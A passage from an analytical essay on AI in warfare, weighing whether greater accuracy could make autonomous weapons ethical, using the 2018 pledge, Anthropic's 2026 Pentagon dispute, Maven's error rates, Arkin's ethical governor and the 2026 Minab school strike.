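Some of the same people had signed the Future of Life Institute's earlier appeal. *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015) warned that autonomous weapons would become "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", cheap enough for terrorists and dictators to buy. It called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control", and by May 2026 it had 34,378 signatures. But it contains no promise about the signatories' own work. According to DSIAC's *Elon Musk, Google DeepMind Founders, and Others Sign Pledge* (2018), they first made one in the 2018 pledge.

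In her ACLU essay, O'Sullivan wrote that Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk had led thousands of researchers in 2014 to promise never to contribute to lethal autonomous weapons, and that she had asked Zeiler to sign. She almost certainly meant the 2018 pledge and confused its history with that of the 2015 open letter. Only the pledge contains that promise, and in 2021 she told The Markup that she had asked Clarifai to "sign the pledge that the Future of Life Institute had put forward". Hawking's involvement fits the letter better, because he died in March 2018, before the pledge existed. The 2014 date matches neither document.

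### The four positions compared

| | Drone-video analysis | Weapons in general | Autonomous weapons | A treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, 2018 | Let its Maven contract lapse, with no general promise to avoid such work | Would not build AI for them | Excluded along with all other weapons | No position |
| Campaign to Stop Killer Robots | Feared it would lead to machines choosing targets | Does not seek to ban them | Wants a ban | Its main goal |
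| The 2018 pledge | Not covered | Not covered if a person decides to kill | Signatories will not make, trade, use or support lethal ones | Calls for international laws |
| Zeiler, 2018–19 | Took the work and defended it | Would not build missiles, but would supply technology useful for them | Expected his technology to end up in them | No known position |

A company that supplied AI for missiles aimed by soldiers would have broken Google's rule but kept the pledge. It was also possible to follow Google's rule fully and still lobby against a treaty. Google's example therefore can't show that Zeiler was wrong about autonomy, even though people often mention its withdrawal and the campaign together.

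### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

A later refusal specifically concerned autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million, and Maven used one of its models. In 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, and the Pentagon canceled the contract and blacklisted it as a supply chain risk.

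According to the AI Safety Newsletter's *AI Layoffs and Automated Warfare*, Anthropic refused to let the military use its AI to carry out attacks autonomously because the AI was not yet reliable enough to avoid harming Americans. If so, Anthropic could drop its refusal once the models became reliable enough, whereas someone who signed the 2018 pledge would have to refuse even a weapon that never made a mistake. This reasoning resembles Zeiler's in treating accuracy as the test, but Anthropic thought its own technology would fail it. Reliability does not obviously explain the company's other restriction, on surveillance.

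The Pentagon then turned to OpenAI. The newsletter describes OpenAI's contract as allowing autonomous attacks, while The Next Web describes it as ruling out autonomous weapons without human oversight. Both could be right if supervising a weapon or deciding when to launch it counts as human oversight.

Anthropic challenged the blacklisting in court. A federal judge ruled in its favor in August 2026 (TechRadar, *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic*), but a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on September 25 (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

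## Would greater accuracy make an autonomous weapon ethical?

Greater accuracy would be a good reason to choose one weapon over another, but it would not be enough to make an autonomous weapon ethical. A military that makes fewer mistakes per attack can still make more in total if it attacks more often. Most field evidence so far is about AI that helps people choose targets, so it doesn't show that a weapon would choose better on its own. Some people also object to a machine deciding to kill, however rarely it errs.

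### Hitting a target and choosing one

A missile is accurate if it lands where someone aimed it. Hitting a lawful target also depends on knowing what is in the building or who is in the truck, so a missile that lands within a meter of its aim point can still hit a clinic by mistake.

Zeiler's claim that AI makes weapons more accurate is easiest to accept for guidance. Better guidance can save lives because missiles are less likely to stray and hit people nearby, and the military may be able to use a smaller warhead. His examples of a weapons cache and a bridge also make choosing a target look easy, because neither one moves or is a person.

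Choosing which people to target is much harder, partly because fighters may be a small share of the people in view. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a drone films 1,000 people and 10 of them are fighters. Its detector correctly flags 95% of the fighters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters | 9.5 | 0.5 | 10 |
| Others | 49.5 | 940.5 | 990 |
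| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

The detector is right about 950 people out of 1,000, so its maker could honestly call it 95% accurate. But only about 16% of the people it flags are fighters (9.5 out of 59). An autonomous weapon that attacked everyone flagged would attack about five civilians for each fighter.

The same detector's flags would be right far more often where fighters are common. If 500 of the 1,000 people were fighters, 95% of those flagged would be fighters. A good test result from a front line is therefore weak evidence of how the weapon would perform in a town. Engineers could also reduce the false alarms. If the detector flagged only 0.1% of civilians and still caught 95% of the fighters, about 91% of the people flagged in the original crowd would be fighters. But that would require a fiftyfold cut in false alarms, which may be impossible if the fighters dress and behave like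 everyone else.

Even the poor detector could be of some use to a person in the loop. An analyst who studied all 59 people and correctly cleared four in five of the civilians would leave about ten civilians in danger instead of fifty, while an officer who quickly approved all 59 would save no civilians.

### Fewer mistakes per strike, but more strikes

The accuracy argument rests on the assumption that soldiers will carry out the mission anyway. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a military makes 100 strikes and 10% of them hit the wrong target. It adopts AI that halves the error rate to 5%, and because finding targets now takes less time and money, it makes 300 strikes. Wrongful strikes rise from 10 to 15. At these error rates, wrongful strikes would increase whenever the military more than doubled its strikes.

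A defender of Zeiler could reply that the extra strikes might save lives by ending the war sooner. That is possible, but the argument would then depend on strategy as well as accuracy.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 gives some reason to doubt the reply. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), the two countries struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven Smart System, and 13,000 in the first month. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but Iran was still fighting in November. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory.

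The strike counts don't show how many attacks the military would have made without AI, or whether its error rate rose or fell. But if Feldstein is right, it is unrealistic to assume that better targeting software leaves the number of attacks unchanged.

### Software that blocks unlawful attacks

The best argument for Zeiler's side is that software could prevent attacks that a soldier would wrongly carry out. People under fire panic and misread what they see. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people, which investigators blamed on errors by overwhelmed personnel. A machine doesn't fear for its life, so it could wait for better evidence before firing.

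The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an "ethical governor" to check a robot's attacks before it makes them. As Galliott and Scholz (2018) describe it in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, the robot's tactical software proposes a lethal action, and the governor compares it with constraints drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Engineers write these constraints in formal logic, including deontic logic, which deals with what is forbidden, permitted or required. The robot may go ahead only if the action satisfies the constraints.

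Some of the rules are hard to write this way. The law forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage, but no agreed formula exists for comparing the two. The governor also needs correct facts. If the detector labels a farmer as a fighter, a governor that relies on that label can apply every rule correctly and still permit an attack on the farmer.

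Galliott and Scholz think Arkin's approach is too ambitious and propose a much simpler weapon. A person chooses the target as usual. The weapon carries software that looks for a short list of things it must not attack, such as a Red Cross symbol or a signal of surrender, and it can also store the locations of schools, hospitals and religious sites. If the weapon unexpectedly finds one of these in the target area, it aborts the strike and logs what happened. They hope to prevent accidents such as a guided bomb hitting a railway bridge just as a passenger train crosses.

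In this design, the software can call off an attack but cannot start one. A false alarm would stop a lawful strike, whereas in the crowd example it could lead to a civilian's death. Commanders might still be tempted to switch the software off if it aborted attacks too often.

An enemy could paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz answer that this is already a war crime, that planners could check suspicious sites with the Red Cross, and that the weapon responds only to protected objects planners didn't expect. Small changes to an object's appearance might also fool the detector. In one experiment they describe, researchers put markings on stop signs that made a program classify every one as a 45-mph speed sign. Another team found that detectors still recognized the altered signs every time. The first team had given its program cropped pictures, which a weapon would not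 have. Galliott and Scholz accept that the problem needs more research.

They call Arkin's governor the most advanced prototype of its type, but neither it nor their own proposal comes with results from a real weapon in combat. Their proposal also supports only part of Zeiler's case. It would use AI to save lives, as he hoped, but a person would still select the target, so it supports AI in weapons but not autonomous weapons. Arkin's governor could be part of an autonomous weapon, but it depends on the harder judgments.

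### Maven's early performance

Maven's early results in Somalia, from late 2017 on, were mixed. During a live American raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in the bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But Kraus reports that more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

An analyst can tolerate that error rate, because dismissing a box around a rock takes only a moment and the next box may show a person everyone else missed. An autonomous weapon with the same error rate would be indefensible. Finding the hidden person is good evidence that AI can help a human screener, but given the error rate, it probably could not have replaced one in 2017.

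Neither result comes from a test in which analysts and the algorithm searched the same footage and researchers knew the right answers. Such a test would also have to count the people each missed, and include a third group of analysts using the algorithm. If that group did best, accuracy would be a reason to keep human analysts. Kraus writes that Maven improved in 2018 but gives no later error rate. Image recognition has advanced a lot since then, so the Somalia figure shouldn't be used to judge what a detector can do in 2026.

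Some of the people who built Maven were already sure that a machine would do at least as well as a human. One, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that "an algorithm would never have taken that shot" because it could have recognized patterns that people missed, and that "the machine can't be worse than a human." He may be right about that shot. But the detectors Maven first sent to Somalia were wrong more than half the time, so if his general claim covers them, it is false unless human screeners were also wrong that often.

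### The Minab school strike

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the Iran war, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 people killed, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher.

The school building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guards naval base next door. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) showed that a fence separated them by 2016 and that the school had a painted sports field. Air Force Times reported that the school also had its own website. But the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still labeled the building as a military target. According to the military's preliminary findings, officers at US Central Command, which ran the war, used that data to set the target coordinates.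 The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst had noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a tool that was not linked to the official target database.

Accounts of AI's part in the strike have changed. In March, officials told the Times that investigators had considered AI and that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. The former officials and others who spoke to Albergotti (2026) for *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people. In October, Bloomberg reported a larger role for Maven, according to EconoTimes. People involved in the internal review said that Maven had recommended the school as one of the sites to attack that day, and that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much. Maven had cut the time spent on target lists from hours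 to minutes. Specialists in preventing civilian harm had not assessed the site.

These accounts can both be true. The original error seems to have been out-of-date records, and Maven may then have made it easier for that error to go unchecked. The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not published its findings by November 26, so AI's share of the blame remains uncertain.

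The UN mission focused on the United States' failure to verify the target, which it found reckless, and concluded that the strike was a war crime, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thought the mission could have made a more convincing legal case.

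The strike on the school in Minab was precise, but nobody should have attacked the school, so better guidance would not have helped. The strike also shows the danger of relying on a human in the loop, since people reviewed the targets and the school was still on the list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Nilza Amaral of the think tank Chatham House, who warned of this danger when she said that "humans may rely too much on the system".

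But no autonomous weapon hit the school, so the strike isn't evidence that one would do worse than people. A weapon that took its targets from the same database would have made the same mistake. Galliott and Scholz's weapon might have aborted the strike, provided its list of schools came from a different source. People made this sort of error long before Maven. In 1999 the CIA relied on old maps and supplied the wrong target in Belgrade, and an airstrike hit the Chinese embassy.

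Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such harm often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He said that AI that merely copies the military's existing tasks can speed up such errors, and that militaries rarely ask for features that would prevent them. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. If that works, it would support Zeiler's hope that AI can save civilians, but this use too doesn't involve an autonomous weapon.

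### O'Sullivan's six objections

In her ACLU essay, O'Sullivan gave six reasons to reject autonomous weapons, and greater accuracy answers only some of them.

Her first two were accidents and hacking. Every detector makes some errors, she wrote, and face recognition often fails more on people with darker skin, who would then be at greater risk. Better training data and testing could reduce both the errors and the disparity, and since soldiers make mistakes too, a fair test would compare their error rate with the weapon's in the same conditions. Hacking is a harder problem because a weapon that can receive an order to stop can also receive a false order from an enemy. Removing the radio link would prevent such false orders, but then nobody could call the weapon back. Engineers can make the link more secure, but probably never completely secure.

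O'Sullivan's third objection was that machine-learning systems are opaque, even to their programmers. Galliott and Scholz, who support AI in weapons, agree that deep-learning systems cannot easily track their own reasoning. A log would help investigators see what the weapon detected and when, and better methods might one day explain the weapon's choices.

An explanation still wouldn't settle who is responsible. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon carelessly is clearly to blame for what it does. If the commander was careful and the weapon did something nobody could have predicted, it seems unfair to blame the commander or the programmer, and it makes no sense to punish the weapon. A state could accept liability in advance and compensate the victims' families, which would be worth doing, but no individual would have decided to kill the victims. Having a person in the loop means there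 is someone to question, though the unpublished Minab inquiry suggests that this doesn't guarantee accountability either.

Her fourth objection was about moral context. The best object-detection software of 2019 could identify a person, she wrote, but not whether someone had forced that person to help the enemy. AI in 2026 can interpret a scene much better, and more progress may weaken this objection further. Militaries could also limit autonomous weapons to targets that need less interpretation, such as radars or warships at sea. But the Ranger's problem of the child by the roadside remains whenever the important fact is someone's intention and the camera can't see it.

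The underlying objection is that dignity requires a decision to kill someone to come from a person who understands what death is and could choose mercy. Better engineering could not meet this objection. One reply is that requiring a person to decide could lead to more deaths. If autonomous weapons killed five civilians where soldiers would have killed ten, anyone who insisted on soldiers would have to justify the other five deaths. It is also doubtful that a victim gains much dignity when an officer spends a few seconds approving the target from a list. The reply would be strong if autonomous weapons were shown to kill far fewer civilians, but nobody has shown this.

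O'Sullivan's last two objections were speed and escalation. She feared that machines would fight faster than people could follow, and wrote that early experiments with swarms had produced a different outcome each time. Designers could limit how many attacks a weapon makes, where, and for how long, or allow such speed only for shooting down rockets, a use the campaign doesn't object to. These limits would be harder to keep if the enemy's weapons had none.

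Escalation has little to do with how well the weapon works. O'Sullivan argued that governments would find it easier to kill if their own soldiers were safe and felt less responsible, and compared this with a firing squad, in which no one knows whose bullet was fatal. Greater accuracy could make the problem worse, because a government can more easily defend a war expected to kill few civilians. The objection also applies to much of modern warfare, since cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones already keep soldiers at a distance, and only political limits on the use of force could answer it.

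### The China argument

Zeiler's argument about China is morally strongest in a case like Taiwan. If China could overwhelm or jam weapons that need an operator, the United States might be unable to defend the island without autonomous ones. That would justify weapons suited to that defense, such as those that attack invading ships, but not a drone that hunts people in a town. The evidence about China's intentions is also thin. When Manson asked a Chinese official about Beijing's plans for AI warfare, the official replied that it is "very difficult to know what's in the mind of your enemy". Chinese officials can make the same argument about American weapons, and if both governments act on it, each gives the other more reason to continue. A treaty could remove that reason if each side could verify the other's compliance, but that would be hard because a software change may be enough to let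 a weapon attack without an operator.
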